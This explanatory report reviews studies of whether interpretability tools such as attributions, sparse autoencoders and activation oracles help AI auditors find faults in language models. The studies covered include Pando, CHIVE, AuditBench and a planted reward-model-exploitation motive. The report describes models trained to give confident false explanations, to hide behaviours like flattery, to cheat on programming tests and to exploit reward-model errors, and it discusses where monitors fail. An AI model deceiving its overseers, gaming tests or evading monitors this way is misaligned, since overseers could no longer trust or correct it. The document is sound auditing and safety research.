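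The researchers established which models were faulty by adding the signal to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the class linked with the signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. Anyone who suspects a particular signal can run the same test without a heat map.

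## Do AI auditors find failures better when they can look inside a model?

Experiments with people are hard to repeat, because someone who has found a fault can't search for it afresh with a different tool. An AI agent can investigate the same model many times and start fresh each time. Researchers can give the agent a tool in some runs and withhold it in others, with the same limit on questions or words in every run. Experiments with people and attributions lacked this kind of equal comparison. The tool's uplift is how much better the agent does with it than without it.

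### Hidden rules in 720 small models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to make yes/no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts, for instance about a car, and the model decides whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A one-fact rule might be to buy any car with more than 200 horsepower.

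A third of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third had learned to confidently describe a false rule based on other facts, and a third had no training in explaining their decisions.

The auditor was a fixed pipeline of two language models. For each model under audit, GPT-5.1 read ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs. Only the tool output changed between conditions, so any systematic difference in prediction accuracy comes from it.

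| Extra information for the auditor | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

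The gradient and RelP rows are attributions, which give each of the ten facts a score. The gradient row uses plain gradients, not Integrated Gradients, and RelP is a related method that uses ideas from relevance propagation. The last two rows use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that can be labelled with a topic, and circuit tracing estimates how such features influence one another and the answer.

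When the models gave no explanation or a false one, attributions added about 3 to 5 points to the auditor's accuracy. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points either way, but every method was tested on the same models and examples, so the comparisons between methods are more precise.

### Why the auditor has to ask first

Among the models that explained themselves truthfully, RelP raised accuracy by 6.4 points over the examples alone, but asking the models for their reasons raised it by 8.8 points and needs no access to their internals. A study that compared only RelP with the examples alone would have reported a substantial benefit from looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Without an auditor that asks questions, a study can't show whether a white-box tool revealed something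 that questioning would have missed.

They also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the tool adds about the answer beyond what the auditor could already work out. A tool can help an ideal predictor only by changing the predictor's probability for "yes", and the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, that average is at most the square root of half the information, measured in natural-log units. If the model's explanation states its rule exactly, the answer is already certain, so the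 information is zero and no tool can help.

A tool can also help by making up for an auditor's poor use of the examples, which may explain some of the uplift in Pando. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples was right 76% to 79% of the time, about as often as the auditor with plain gradients. The program had no access to the models' internals or explanations, but it had the advantage of knowing that every rule was a tree. RelP beat the program by 2.6 points when models gave no explanation, but by only 0.2 points when they gave a false one.

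### What the attributions added

Attributions helped auditors identify which facts a rule used much more than they helped them find the rule itself. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to score the overlap between the facts in the auditor's rule and those in the true rule. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 by almost 17 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised accuracy by less than 5 points. For rules with four facts, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An auditor who knows that horsepower matters still has to work out its threshold and how it combines with the other facts.

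To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each method gave to five of the facts in 80 car-buying models. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19.0% of the variation in those from plain gradients. It accounted for only 2.3% with the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into predictions of words, while the identity of the fact accounted for 46.8%. Such a method might give "colour" a high score in every model, even those that ignore colour.

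Better engineering may not improve these results much. An AI research agent, Claude Code, spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the auditor. The best version was more accurate than RelP by 2.0 points on the car-buying models and by 1.4 points on the other two kinds of decision. Both differences could be largely due to chance.

Attributions helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over using the examples alone grew to about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. But the auditor could not choose its examples. An investigator who can choose would normally change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes, and Pando does not show whether attributions would still help in that case. The models are also tiny by current standards, and each input labels the facts that might matter, unlike a photograph or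 an ordinary conversation.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, developed an auditor called CHIVE that does choose its own tests. It looks for odd behaviour that nobody planted:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
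3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have an AI judge rate how well the results support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs about $1.90, or $0.90 with fewer tests and responses. Both figures exclude the cost of running the model under investigation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part produces a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by saying that the function returns values from 2 to 9.

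The agent then renamed the two parameters to a and b, which doesn't change the function's output, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. That shortcut gives the right answer whenever programmers choose accurate names, so a test set of well-written code would be unlikely to expose it.

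CHIVE found this using only the model's inputs and outputs. An attribution might have pointed to "max" and "min" sooner, but the agent would still have had to rename them to confirm the cause.

### Can activations predict what an edit will do?

Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to test three tools that read activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
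- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation in ordinary prose. During training, a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the first is rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate.
- A sparse autoencoder, as in Pando, lists the labelled features that are active at a given point in the text.

These methods describe what a model may be representing at some point in the text, whereas input attributions, such as Integrated Gradients and RelP, describe which parts of the input led to its answer. The results for these methods therefore don't show how well input attributions would do on the same task.

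For each edit, a predictor agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues used only edits with clear results, meaning that the frequency changed by at least 50 points or by at most 15. In some runs, the agent could also call one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 edits to Gemma-3-27B's prompts, where guessing gives 50%.

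| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't lead to any improvement.

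The tools' output often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement in the text descriptions for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. "xqc" was the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and when the agent changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. But the descriptions had suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and the predictor had concluded that changing the prompt would make no difference.

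Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit has little practical value, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They regard the test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. The negative result makes it less likely that activations would help with those harder questions, but doesn't rule it out. The experiment also didn't measure whether the tools help an auditor notice odd behaviour in the first place.

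### Planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether an auditor can work out what is wrong with a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

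With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%, and two others reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three use a second model to prepare many different inputs at once. Simpler versions that left this work to the auditor gave no benefit (34.5% to 35.0%), partly because the auditor made little use of them. The budget did not count the tools' output, so some of the three tools' advantage may come from extra computation.

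White-box tools helped on only some models. The auditor's average success rate on the easiest group of models to audit was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. The white-box tools made almost no difference on a second group, and they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the strongest training against disclosure. The best black-box tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained in one particular way, but no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

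A sparse autoencoder did help with some individual behaviours. The auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. But the auditor succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools with informative output often didn't improve the auditor's results. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. People had similar trouble with heat maps that a trained classifier could read. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence.

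AuditBench, Pando and CHIVE cover only text models, so they don't show whether heat maps would help an AI auditor find a vision-language model's shortcuts sooner.

### A hidden motive

The best evidence for reading activations comes from a test with a different planted fault, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The habits all came from a hidden, learned tendency to exploit supposed errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's responses during training.

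Anthropic's summary of this research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with text descriptions of the model's activations, but no access to its training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found this behavior identified in the descriptions as a known reward-model bias.

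This is a real improvement, but the conditions favoured the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer where earlier research on the same model had located the relevant information, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rule undervalued it. The descriptions mainly helped auditors connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

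Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the same kind of tool worked on planted faults but not on ordinary behaviour. Narrow training to plant a fault can leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current conversation, such as references to reward models in the middle of a recipe, so an auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. But when Gemma misreads randomNum, the cause is a pair of names in the prompt, and a description that mentions those names looks normal.

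Karvonen and colleagues also question whether auditors need the descriptions to come up with explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported four cases in which descriptions pointed to the cause of a behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language because some of its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In all four cases, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote these accounts already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, and an auditor would still have to test each guess.

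### From audits to monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team sees more practical value in looking inside models than the uplift experiments suggest. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

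Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. But in May the company said that these autoencoders take too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, and warned that their descriptions can be false.

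The case for such monitors rests largely on the weakness of black-box monitoring, which relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning. When the models in Pando gave true explanations, auditors did best by asking them, but asking made the auditors slightly less accurate when the explanations were false. Lindsey is concerned that black-box monitoring will become less dependable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

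Unlike the auditors in these experiments, a monitor has to flag suspicious activity among huge numbers of conversations, and it can be useful even if someone else has to establish the cause. CHIVE's negative result concerns the cause of a behaviour already known to be odd, so it does not contradict Lindsey's view. But an argument for such monitors does not show how much they help. Measuring that would require comparing how many real problems reviewers catch with and without them for the same effort.
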